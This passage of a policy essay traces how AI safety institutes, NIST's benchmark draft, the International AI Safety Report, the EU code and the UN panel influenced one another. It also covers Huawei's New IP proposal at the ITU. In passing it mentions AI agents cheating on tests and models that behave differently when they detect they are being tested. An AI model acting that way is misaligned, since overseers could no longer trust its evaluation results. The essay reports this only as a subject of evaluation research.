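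The network changed more slowly. Its directors met in Vancouver in July 2025, and the Australian Department of Industry named nine people who attended, including Lucilla Sioli of the EU's AI Office, Oliver Ilott of the British institute and Akiko Murakami of the Japanese one. Kenya was not on the list. Singapore and Britain published the results of the network's third joint test, on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cybersecurity. Australia and Canada led a research agenda on AI-generated content, so work on a subject that the Americans had put first in San Francisco continued for a while after the US government lost interest in it.

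The members met again in early December 2025, in San Diego, with CAISI as host. They dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from the network's name, and Britain took the new post of Network Coordinator. In DSIT's press release, the British government attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The founding text, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), contains the word "safety" sixteen times in little more than a page. The twenty pages of guidance that the network finished in July 2026 contain it only in the names of organisations and the titles of documents.

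| Date | Occasion | Who led | What came out of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Seoul summit | South Korea and Britain, as hosts | Statement of intent |
| November 2024 | Launch in San Francisco | United States, as chair | Mission statement, six qualities of a risk assessment, research agenda on synthetic content |
| July 2025 | Vancouver | Singapore and Britain on tests, Australia and Canada on research | Results of the agent test, agenda on AI-generated content |
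| December 2025 | San Diego | United States as host, Britain as incoming coordinator | New name |
| February 2026 | Before the AI summit in India | Britain, as coordinator | Eight points of consensus, five open questions |
| July 2026 | Seoul | Britain, as coordinator | First best-practice guidance |

No public document shows who proposed the new name, but the order of events suggests it came from the two members that had already dropped the word "safety" at home. Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea all still have an AI safety institute, and Australia had announced its own only days before the San Diego meeting. The worked example of the five countries and their chair suggests why these members might have agreed anyway. Refusing risked a network without the United States, which has most of the leading developers, and that would have been worse for them than a new name. They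 may also not have minded much, since the members had always spent most of their time on testing.

### Two accounts of one consensus

In February 2026 the British and American agencies each published an account of what the members had agreed after San Diego. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* presents the eight points as the members' common view and does not single out anyone's contribution. It does not mention the American draft, which had been public for two weeks.

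NIST described the consensus differently, as a reflection of CAISI's own work, including the draft. It also said that CAISI founded the network, takes part in it to advance American values, and will continue to advocate for US interests. The wording about American values comes from America's AI Action Plan.

The claim about founding overstates the American role, since ten countries and the EU had laid the groundwork in Seoul, and CAISI did not yet exist under that name. The Americans were largely right about the draft, though, as the July guidance confirmed. Members are more likely to use a text presented as everyone's, so a coordinator has good reason to present it that way. An American agency whose new mandate includes "dominance" in standards has good reason to claim the same text as its own. As Verdier argued about regulators in general, officials in a network still have to satisfy people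 at home.

American values are hard to find in the eight points themselves. Members agreed, for instance, that an evaluation needs a clear objective and that others should be able to repeat it. The final point, that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, is closer to the interests of Singapore or Kenya than to anything in CAISI's mandate.

The members' disagreements are clearer in the five questions they left open. One was whether evaluators should start from a risk model, an explicit theory of how the ability they measure could lead to harm. The same governments had treated risk assessment as one of their three main subjects in November 2024, but fifteen months later they could not agree that a test needs a risk model, partly because some tests only compare models' general performance.

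### An American plan and British editing

NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, draws on CAISI's work with leading American AI organisations and on research at NIST and elsewhere, according to NIST. It is meant mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI at developers, companies that use AI or outside testers. The draft has three parts, on choosing objectives and benchmarks, implementing and running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results, followed by a glossary.

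*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers the first two parts of the American draft in the same order and under almost the same headings, and also ends with a list of terms. It takes three design principles from the draft: results should be comparable, tests should resemble real use, and costs should be controlled. It refers to the draft by name ten times before the bibliography, usually to point readers to more detail. It omits the draft's part on analysing and reporting, but keeps some of its advice on uncertainty in the section on debugging.

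Several clues suggest that British officials did the editing. The British institute had said in February that it would lead the work of turning the consensus into detailed guidance. The spelling is British, and each page is marked "OFFICIAL", a security classification that the British and Australian governments both use. The document is written for third-party evaluators, outside firms that test models for others, rather than for everyone who runs tests. That fits British policy, which aims to build an industry of such firms.

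Most of the web pages in the bibliography carry the access date 27 March 2026, four days before the American comment period closed. The network was therefore already working from the draft before NIST had received all the public's criticism of it. The network must have edited the list later, because the same access date follows a Singaporean document dated 20 May. In July it still cited the initial public draft.

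Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), one of the last comments, urged NIST to consider the university's research on whether AI agents perform reliably. The network's guidance cites that research in its note on agents, so the point reached the international text even though the template lacked it. Outsiders cannot trace most of the other comments because NIST did not plan to publish the feedback on this draft, unlike the comments on its zero drafts.

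The 27 references can be sorted by the home of the lead author or publisher:

| Origin | Government bodies | Universities, companies and non-profits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Joint or mixed, British and American | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Singapore | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| European Union | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Israel | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The table involves some judgement, since a few papers have authors in several countries, but the general picture is clear enough. More than half of the references are American, but Britain supplied more of the official ones. None comes primarily from the other six members: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea. The references also include none of the network's own joint tests, even though it had run three.

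Counting references by country understates the British contribution, because British officials co-wrote some of the work that counts as American. Cozmin Ududec, a researcher at the British institute, is a named author of seven of the 27 references, including three that American universities led. Maia Hamin, who wrote a CAISI paper on how AI agents cheat in tests, also co-wrote a British and American paper on reading test logs, and the guidance recommends both. This overlap in authorship is probably the best public evidence of how the shared officials work. They write papers together, and committees can later cite them.

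### What "elicitation" adds

To get the best out of a model, evaluators may rewrite the instructions, let the model reason for longer or give it several attempts. NIST calls this "performance optimization". In its guidance, the network instead kept "capability elicitation", the British institute's term, and noted the American equivalent.

The two terms describe similar work done for different reasons. An engineer optimises performance so that a product does its job well. An evaluator elicits a capability because the model may be able to do something, perhaps something dangerous, that doesn't show up in ordinary use. The document narrowed this difference by defining elicitation as drawing out ability to whatever level suits the test's purpose, not necessarily the maximum. But it also warned that weak elicitation can make a model look less capable than it is, the mistake that most worries the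 British institute.

Along with the term, the guidance brings in more of the British method by referring readers to the British institute's protocol for splitting a benchmark into three separate sets of questions. The split keeps evaluators from tuning the model on the same questions they use to score it. They use a handful of questions to explore, typically 70 to 80 per cent to tune their prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the score they report.

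With a 200-question benchmark, an evaluator might use 4 questions to explore, 150 to tune and 46 for the final test. A model that gets 38 of the 46 right scores 83 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 69 to 91 per cent. The same score on all 200 questions would have an interval of about 77 to 88. The split therefore guards against a flattering score but makes the score much less precise. According to the source, the percentages used for the split are a rule of thumb, and a large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning.

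Singapore's influence is easiest to see in the testing advice for businesses. The advice cites a starter kit from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority three times, on setting objectives, the number of trials and automated graders. It names Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot as examples of testing software, but no American program.

### What the members left out

The guidance covers only tests that a machine can grade and that somebody else has already written. The members excluded these kinds of evaluation:

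- tests of safeguards, in which evaluators attack a model to see whether its protections hold
- tests of agents, including long tasks with tools
- propensity tests, which measure how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do
- assessments by experts of professional-level work
- uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps a person
- open-world evaluations, in which a model works on a realistic task outside a fixed test

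They also excluded advice on writing new tests and on interpreting results. Some of the missing subjects matter most to anyone worried about severe harm. A benchmark can show that a model knows how to write a cyberattack, but a test of safeguards is needed to find out whether a criminal could get the model to do it, and a propensity test to find out whether the model might try it unasked.

There are ordinary reasons for starting small. The writers expected new evaluators to begin with automated tests and said the other areas may follow. Published advice on breaking safeguards could help attackers. The members also had not settled, in February, how to test a whole system instead of a model alone. It is still surprising that the guidance omits agents, because Britain and Singapore had led the joint agent test a year before, and the American draft, which also covers agents, could have served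 as a starting text. The guidance refers readers who want to test agents to that draft and to three American papers, so in effect the members relied on national and academic texts where they had none of their own.

A comparison with the eight points of February shows what else fell away.

| Agreed in February 2026 | In the July 2026 guidance |
|---|---|
| Set clear objectives | Yes, in detail |
| Make tests transparent and repeatable | Yes, through records of settings, versions and logs |
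| Match the test conditions to the purpose | Yes, under elicitation |
| Build in quality checks | Yes, under debugging |
| Strengthen validity | Yes |
| Report each evaluation separately | No |
| Make headline findings easy to understand | No |
| Consider different languages and cultures | No |

The two missing points on reporting belong to the part of the American draft that was dropped. The missing point on languages and cultures, however, bears directly on choosing a test, because safeguards that hold in English may fail in Swahili. The mission statement had recognised the importance of cultural and linguistic diversity, and the first joint test covered several languages, but the guidance's only mention of languages is that AI crosses them.

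### How other members used it

While Britain edited the common text, other members wrote papers on the questions that February had left open. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) links to three of these papers. Singapore's covers how to test whole systems, France's advises evaluators with small budgets to start from the decision that a test will inform, and Canada's covers what to disclose. The Canadian page also links to a paper from the safety unit of the EU's AI Office. The EU has binding rules on risk, and its paper deals with the risks a test is meant to examine. This division of labour left testing methods to the two countries with the most published work on them.

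Australia's industry department published a page about the guidance on 24 July. The page presents the guidance as the work of NAAIMES, an international network, and notes that the Australian AI Safety Institute contributed. It recommends the guidance to firms that assess models for governments and businesses. It lists the exclusions accurately and links to the British institute's site, but does not mention NIST. An Australian tester would have to open the document to learn that it builds on an American draft. The department also avoids the term "elicitation" and describes the step as adjusting prompts, settings and scoring methods to measure a model fairly.

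The Canadian institute continued to acknowledge the American source. ISED's page cites NIST AI 800-2 and the network's guidance and describes its own proposals as consistent with both. The proposals cover all kinds of evaluation, a wider scope than either document. Under the proposals, evaluators should state what a test is for, describe the method and the model's settings, report uncertainty, and declare any ties to the developer. They should withhold material that would help attackers, as well as part of the question set, because a developer could otherwise train a new model on it.

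Canada thus brought back the subject of reporting, which the network had cut from its American template. It also points readers to an American source, CAISI's template for evaluation reports, while warning that templates must stay flexible. How flexible they should be was the only open question from February that no member had taken up as a separate subject.

The Canadian page gives an example of why reports should include uncertainty. A model that gets 83 of 100 questions right might score anywhere from 74 to 89 per cent on similar questions, so it may be no worse than a model that got 87. A purchasing official who saw only the two scores would assume the second model was better, and could end up choosing the wrong model.

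### Whose safety philosophy?

The guidance covers the quality of evidence in detail but barely addresses which harms count or who must show that a product is safe. Its example purposes include comparing models, measuring the risk of cyber misuse and screening job applicants, and it does not rank them. It places no duties on developers, and whoever pays for a test decides what to look for and what to do about the result.

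One reading is that the members found a neutral core that every government can use. A European regulator can require good tests under the AI Act, an American agency can ask for them when it buys software, and both can use the same methods. According to the footnote on the EU's code of practice, the code already requires tests to be valid and reproducible, which supports this reading.

However, a text without duties or a list of harms resembles the American approach of 2025 and 2026 more closely than any other. In their common text, the members kept only one of the three subjects from San Francisco, the one that suits voluntary testing. The EU's concern with rights appears in a footnote and an example. Britain's concern with severe surprises has left more traces, in the term "elicitation" and in a passage on models that behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. According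 to the text, evaluators should report any sign of this, and a model's silence doesn't prove that it hasn't noticed.

The rival explanation is that the United States and Britain had the most practice, and there is good evidence for this. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a law firm's summary, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft among the companies that had submitted models to CAISI. The agency had also published on the statistics of benchmarks, in NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. If expertise decided the matter, we would expect the guidance to borrow from several countries according to their strengths. It roughly does, taking its structure from the United States, its approach to elicitation from Britain and its advice on business applications from Singapore.

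Experience doesn't explain why the structure was American, though. The British institute has about eight times CAISI's budget and had led or co-led joint tests in both 2024 and 2025. But its advice was spread over blog posts and research papers, while NIST had a single numbered document that covered the whole process. This supports Büthe and Mattli's argument that the first complete draft has the advantage. It also counts against the idea that a country's text is adopted because its official is in charge, since Britain held the coordinating post but built on the text of the previous chair.

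Experience also doesn't explain the choice of subject very well. Britain had the staff and the record to write about safeguards or agents, and the EU had them to write about risk. The members settled on how to run a benchmark, a subject all ten could accept. In the worked example, a committee that needs everyone's consent ends up close to the position of its most reluctant member. From 2025, the United States was probably the most reluctant member on any question of safety. Other members may also have preferred to avoid harder subjects, but confirming this would require the unpublished drafts.

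The direction of influence is also less certain than it appears from the citations. CAISI had tested models with the British since 2024 and heard the other members' views in San Diego about eight weeks before it released the draft, so some of what the network took from NIST may have originated with the British.

### An adviser at home

The American agency was losing influence in Washington while its draft was spreading abroad. At the San Francisco launch in 2024, the US institute announced that it would lead a taskforce on the national security risks of AI, with the National Security Agency (NSA) as a member. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, reversed these roles, putting the NSA in the lead.

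Under the order, as published in the Federal Register, the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA build the classified tests of hacking ability and design the voluntary framework for access to new models. They must consult several officials, including NIST's director. The NSA's director then decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order lists officials the director must consult on that decision, and none are from NIST.

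Even the consultative role seems to have been a late addition. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, describes the order as a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump rejected on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it. Only the signed version added the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, to the list of those to consult. Davis Wright Tremaine still expected the tests to draw on CAISI, because so much of the government's technical expertise is there.

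The international guidance therefore includes only the public part of the American approach. Other countries can copy the method for running a benchmark, but the threshold at which the United States considers a model dangerous is classified, and the American agency in the network doesn't set it. This weakens the claim that all of the American safety philosophy has spread through NAAIMES.

The agency has been short of leaders as well. On 21 July, the same week that the network's guidance came out, Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reported that Fall had resigned after three months. His predecessor had lasted only days, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. In November the agency, by then called CAISSI, still had no permanent director. It had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular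 AI systems performed, whereas Canada advises evaluators to publish as much as they safely can.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that three senior agency officials would answer to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Critics told the Associated Press that this could politicise the agency's findings, while others thought it might bring more money and attention. The move would put the American officials in the network closer to the president than their counterparts are to their own heads of government.

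None of this stopped the draft from spreading, since it was already public and the other members could use it without anyone from CAISI in the room. The turmoil may matter more for the next text, because the network plans to turn to agents and someone will have to revise NIST AI 800-2, again the nearest official template. Differences in vocabulary could also make that work harder. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that American diplomats must now use the president's term in emails, speeches, websites and official titles. The department, which co-hosted the network's launch, will therefore use a different term from its nine partners, who still say "AI".

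## The same experts on several AI panels

Michael Repacholi, who held more overlapping posts than anyone else in the dispute over radio limits, was a scientist, not a regulator. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, is a similar figure in AI policy. He chairs the International AI Safety Report (the "Safety Report"), a survey of research on the most advanced AI. He also chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and he co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize. None of these is a government post. If independent experts carry ideas between bodies, the same people should sit on several of them, and the same ideas should then appear in the texts those bodies produce.

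### How the Safety Report is written

Governments at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 agreed to support a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI, which Britain commissioned. An interim version, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), was ready for the Seoul summit. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), came out before the Paris summit. The second, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out before the India summit.

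The UK institute, which also coordinates NAAIMES, supplied eight of the ten people in the secretariat for the first edition of the Safety Report and nine of the fourteen for the second. The rest came from Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. Bengio wrote that the British government had agreed to give the scientists complete independence, and both editions state that the writers had full discretion over the content. The Safety Report names its writers, which makes it easier to check than the Basel accord in that respect, but it doesn't show who wrote which passage or what the secretariat changed.

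The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* had 96 contributors: Bengio, a scientific lead, a lead writer, 28 other writers, 32 senior advisers and an advisory panel of 33. Thirty governments, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated one member of that panel. Many of the nominees were officials, such as the British technology ministry's chief scientific adviser. Panel members could comment on drafts but not approve them. According to the British government's page on the panel, they are also meant to "share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries".

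For the second edition, outside specialists read early drafts in their own fields. The writers then sent a combined draft to the advisory panel, the senior advisers, and selected companies and civil society groups, and decided which comments to accept. The published account mentions no open call for comments. Fourteen companies reviewed the first edition and eighteen reviewed the second. OpenAI was added for the second, and Zhipu, the only Chinese company on the first list, was no longer on the list. The *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the page that sets out the project's principles, allows the writers to record dissenting views where they can't agree.

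The chair has some freedom to act alone. Writing on the first edition finished on 5 December 2024, and soon afterwards OpenAI announced test results for a model called o3 that were far better than earlier ones. Bengio, the chair, added a note in his own name, without needing 95 colleagues to agree on the wording. He warned that AI had advanced since the writing finished and that the trend could have profound implications for the risks.

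Of the second edition's 24 senior advisers, 23 had advised on the first, though the lead writers were new. Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann, who had led the writing of the first edition, planned the second. *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an update on technical safeguards by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), gives their title as interim leads. The second edition had a narrower scope, concentrating on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It left subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright to others, partly to avoid repeating the UN panel's work.

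The United States is also missing from the second edition's list of countries that nominated advisers. The first edition had an adviser from the US Commerce Department, and the British list of July 2025 still named a lawyer from the same department. Researchers at American universities continued to write for the Safety Report as individuals, so much of the country's scientific input continued without an official adviser.

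### Nine people on more than one list

The other two groups are easier to define. The EU's AI Office picked thirteen chairs and vice-chairs to draft the code, which gives companies a voluntary way to show they comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists all thirteen. The UN's *Panel Members* lists the 40 people on the scientific panel.

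The count below includes the 96 contributors to the January 2025 Safety Report, the code's 13 chairs and vice-chairs, and the UN panel's 40 members. It excludes secretariat staff, reviewers and people who were only thanked.

| Person | Safety Report, January 2025 | EU code | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair | Chair, technical risk mitigation | Co-chair |
| Daniel Privitera | Lead writer | Vice-chair, technical risk mitigation | – |
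| Rishi Bommasani | Writer | Vice-chair, transparency | – |
| Marietje Schaake | Senior adviser | Chair, governance | – |
| Nuria Oliver | Spain's nominee | Co-chair, transparency | – |
| Hoda Heidari | Writer | – | Member |
| Teresa Ludermir | Senior adviser | – | Member |
| Bernhard Schölkopf | Senior adviser | – | Member |
| Balaraman Ravindran | India's nominee | – | Member |

The three lists have 149 places and 139 different people, of whom nine appear more than once. Only Bengio is on all three. Five of the code's 13 drafters had worked on the Safety Report, compared with five of the UN panel's 40 members. The named writers and senior advisers of the 2026 edition add nobody to the table.

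The overlap depends on which roles count. If only chairs and writers count, the Safety Report shares three people with the code and two with the UN panel. If reviewers and people thanked also count, seven of the code's thirteen drafters had some connection to the report, including Nitarshan Rajkumar, who is thanked in the 2025 edition, and Markus Anderljung, who informally reviewed the 2026 edition.

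Including more bodies would also turn up more shared experts. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) reports on a scientific exchange on AI safety held that May. Two of its three lead writers, Stephen Casper and Mindermann, had worked on the Safety Report, as had one of the writing coordinators, Kwan Yee Ng, and the contributors Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. Staff of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority served as the secretariat, as British officials do for the Safety Report.

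Officials from the offices that helped select experts for the other bodies may matter as much as the experts. Amandeep Gill, the UN's nominee to the Safety Report's advisory panel, heads the UN digital office, which helped review candidates for the UN's own panel. Juha Heikkilä, the EU's nominee, works for the AI Office, which chose the code's drafters. Both are shared officials in the ordinary sense, and through them both offices could assess Bengio's team closely. No public record shows whether either man recommended anyone.

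The UN list is another case where a count by nationality hides members' ties to the United States. The United States, China and Germany have two members each, and 34 other countries have one. But five members who count towards Iran, Italy, Latvia, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Senegal work in the United States, so at least seven of the 40 are based there. Members from Ethiopia, France, Germany and Italy work for Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, so all four count as American by employer.

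### One term with two meanings

"Systemic risk" came into AI policy from finance, where it means the danger that one bank's failure will bring down others. The EU's 2024 AI Act legally defines the term for AI as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale to the companies and people who use those models.

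The EU AI Act's concern with loss of control, the possibility that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, came from the Bletchley summit, where governments warned in their declaration of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". EU negotiators settled the Act a month later, and its recital 110, which gives examples of systemic risk, repeats the phrase and credits it to "international approaches". The EU had signed the declaration, so the wording could reach Brussels without the help of an independent expert.

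| Text | What "systemic risk" covers | Where loss of control belongs |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Risks specific to the most capable models that can spread at scale | An example of systemic risk |
| Safety Report, January 2025 | Jobs, the global gap in AI research, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright | Malfunctions |
| EU code, July 2025 | The Act's definition, with four risks that companies must always assess | One of the four |
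| Safety Report, February 2026 | Jobs and human autonomy | Malfunctions |
| UN panel's preliminary report, July 2026 | Not among the titles of its seven subject areas | A warning that reliable methods of control lag behind capabilities |

Bengio, Privitera and Bommasani worked on the 2025 Safety Report and the code in the same autumn, but the two documents use "systemic risk" differently. The Safety Report classes mass unemployment as a systemic risk and a hacking tool that escapes its users' control as a malfunction. Under the code, the escaped hacking tool is a systemic risk, and mass unemployment counts only if it comes from capabilities that only the most advanced models have. The overlap in people did not produce a common vocabulary because the code had to use the Act's terms in the Act's sense.

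The code and the 2025 Safety Report cover similar risks, though their labels match less closely. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the code's four compulsory risks as loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The report has a chapter on each, or on something close to it. The code's drafters may have borrowed the list from the report, but they could also have taken most of it from the law they were implementing, since recital 110 had already mentioned weapons, hacking and control.

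By 2026 the Safety Report had moved closer to the European idea of systemic risk without adopting the term. Its "emerging risks" arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, which is roughly what EU lawyers mean by systemic risks. Bengio and colleagues justify this focus by quoting the Bletchley Declaration, which is therefore a common source for both texts.

The idea has since become more practical. The European Commission reports that its scientific panel, a separate group of experts who advise on the AI Act, held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about loss-of-control incidents. The panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had informally reviewed the 2026 Safety Report.

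The shared experts may have done more to spread a view about how much proof governments need before acting, the issue that divided scientists over radio waves. The 2026 Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. It recommends no policy. The code resolves the dilemma by recognising the precautionary principle, particularly where data are too poor for a complete assessment. According to Tanner and colleagues, the UN panel's preliminary report made the case against waiting, arguing that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act on it.

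The precautionary principle was part of EU law long before Bengio took up AI policy, so the code's drafters didn't need to get it from him. The UN wording is a better candidate for an idea that Bengio brought from one body to the other, since he leads both and the argument is central to both texts. But the argument is also familiar from climate policy, and any of the other 39 members could have raised it.

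The borrowing is explicit in a statement that the chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the code's safety chapter published when the code came out. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces it. They urged the Commission to hire as the British institute does, with its own head-hunters, recruiting trips to California, much higher pay and quicker decisions. They also called their chapter the best framework of its kind in the world and hoped it could be "a starting point for global standards". One of them was about to become co-chair of a UN panel.

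### Criticism of the UN panel

The UN panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. A week later, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticised it in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, on the website Tech Policy Press. They were worried about influence from both industry and governments.

On industry, they noted that the panel names its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions, and publishes no declarations of its members' interests. They said these gaps are not evidence of capture, but are the reason the panel should disclose each member's interests in detail. The panel warns that AI companies do many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet it relies on those companies' data for its claims about what AI can do. On governments, they noted that the General Assembly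 appoints the members and that the panel times its reports for a UN meeting. The secretariat also sits in the UN digital office, which has its own policies to promote. They could not tell whether governments may alter the text, as happens at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

Tucker and colleagues' most relevant criticism is that the panel gave too much space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk and too little to the harms of AI systems already in use. They wrote that this emphasis mirrors the research agendas of some of the panel's most prominent members. They did not doubt the members' integrity, but they objected that the panel never explains how it chose and ranked its topics, so readers can't tell whether the choices reflect considered judgement or the members' own preferences.

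The titles of the panel's seven subject areas offer only limited support for this. One combines human rights, information and democracy, and another includes child safety, the speciality of Sonia Livingstone, a British member. The panel also documents links between flattering chatbots and severe mental health problems. Its work therefore covers other members' interests too, though the titles don't show how much space each subject received.

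The critics also complained that the panel treats existing rules, including the EU AI Act, as inadequate for the most advanced models instead of building on them. If Bengio had used his UN post to export the European code, they would have had the opposite complaint. Apparently, an expert who serves on several panels doesn't always carry the text of one into the next.

Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the panel's 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates reviewed by the ITU, UNESCO and the UN digital office, and that they would serve in a personal capacity. According to UN News (2026), Gill said the UN looked for recognised expertise and also considered region and gender. The list has 19 women and 21 men from all five UN regions. The General Assembly then voted on the list, and according to the UN, the United States requested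 a recorded vote.

Another defence is that few people know the most advanced AI well, so the same specialists will end up on every serious panel. This is plausible for the code, whose drafters needed detailed knowledge of how companies test their models and could not have a financial interest in those companies. It is less convincing for the UN, which found 35 members who had not worked on the first Safety Report. The shortage may apply mainly to the top posts, where an institution wants someone scientists and governments both already know.

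These replies concern how members got their seats, while Tucker and colleagues mainly asked what members do once they have them. An open call can't reveal that a member holds shares in an AI company. Before the UN created the panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested allowing up to three experts with industry ties in each working group. Publishing declarations of interest would be a smaller step, which the European Commission already takes for its own scientific panel.

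The critics also disclosed connections of their own. Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and EU grants help fund the laboratory where all five authors work. Tech Policy Press has received money from the Omidyar Network. In a field this small, the people best placed to criticise a panel may well have advised the institution that set it up. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke, who once negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, calls the balance between science and politics on such panels fragile.

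### Closer on risks than on priorities

On 23 July 2026, officials and experts discussed the summer's AI summits under a rule that kept speakers anonymous. According to Tanner and colleagues, participants thought that international forums were converging on the risks of AI, partly because of the Safety Report and the UN panel's report. Both reports cover job losses, biological weapons, threats to personal autonomy, deepfake harassment and cyberattacks, and both find that methods for measuring and reducing risks before release are inadequate. The participants were well informed, but they were giving their impressions rather than measuring convergence, and events such as the rise in AI-assisted hacking could also have contributed to any convergence.

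National laws offer firmer evidence. Participants noted that the Safety Report's three categories (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) appear in Chinese AI law, where they guide efforts to track incidents. China has no seat in NAAIMES, but it nominated an adviser to the Safety Report. Yao and Zhang, both of Tsinghua University in Beijing, are senior advisers. These advisers may have helped introduce the categories in China, as members of the advisory panel were supposed to do. Chinese officials could also have read the report themselves, since it is free and public. California's law on reporting AI incidents also draws on the Safety Report.

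Governments and experts agree less about what to do first. Before the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, organisers gathered more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. Only governments gave top priority to capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack computing power, skills and institutions. Most other groups ranked safety first.

The Safety Report has moved away from the governments' priority. The 2025 edition had a chapter on the global divide in AI research, but the 2026 edition does not. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, though, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw tied safety to fair access to computing power and data. The UN panel took up the divide, reporting that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power of the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. The panel argued that the gap comes from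 unequal capacity to influence how AI develops, as well as unequal access to AI.

A government can therefore accept the experts' list of risks and still spend its money on data centres and training. The UN panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence, and left the choice to the governments in the Global Dialogue. The Dialogue so far has a mandate for only one more meeting, in New York in May 2027. The panel's members will serve until February 2029.

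## When the officials were in place and the rule did not travel

In most of the cases so far, a national text spread abroad. Anyone who studied only those cases would overestimate the influence of shared officials, because officials in equally good posts have also backed texts that did not spread. Four other conditions seem to matter: a home government that keeps its position, a large market, support from other members, and a finished text that others can use. Each case below lacked at least one.

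### New IP

The Internet Protocol (IP), which the IETF maintains, is the set of rules networks use to address packets of data and pass them on. In September 2019 Huawei, the operators China Mobile and China Unicom, and China's industry ministry presented a paper called "New IP, Shaping Future Network" to the group that advises the ITU on its standards work, proposing that the ITU design a replacement for IP. According to the Internet Society (2020), a non-profit that promotes the open internet, they wanted a "strategic transformation" of the ITU's standards arm, which would design a new network and new protocols in its next study period.

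Huawei proposed New IP to meet needs that a temporary ITU committee was still studying, such as holographic calls and remote control with almost no delay. Badran (2022), in *Internet Evolution Approaches*, dates that committee to February 2018 and its final reports to June 2020. Huawei therefore made its proposal nine months before the end of the study that might have shown whether New IP was needed.

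Chinese companies and officials were well placed. Houlin Zhao was the ITU's secretary-general, and a Huawei employee chaired Study Group 16. Richard Li of Huawei's subsidiary Futurewei chaired the temporary committee. In November 2019 Russ Housley, a former chair of the IETF, warned colleagues that the committee's work was an effort to "take over significant standards work" from the IETF (Housley, 2019, *ITU-T SG13 / FG NET-2030*). By then Study Group 16 had sent the advisory group its comments on the proposal, and ITU-T's *LS/r on new IP, shaping future network* (2019) lists a Huawei employee as the contact.

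The opponents had people in useful posts too. Bruce Gracie of Ericsson chaired the advisory group. On 30 March 2020, the IETF's chair, Alissa Cooper, sent a formal reply, *Response to "LS on New IP, Shaping Future Network"*. She copied it to Gracie and to Scott Mansfield, another Ericsson employee, who handled the IETF's relations with the ITU.

The Chinese academic network CERNET (2020) published a translation of the reply for readers in China. The IETF argued that replacing the existing protocols with a top-down design would be harmful, because it would probably create networks that could not connect to each other. It saw no evidence that the existing protocols could not evolve to meet the needs the proposers described. It also asked the ITU to refuse proposals to change IETF technology until the IETF had discussed them, and promised to treat proposals about ITU technology the same way.

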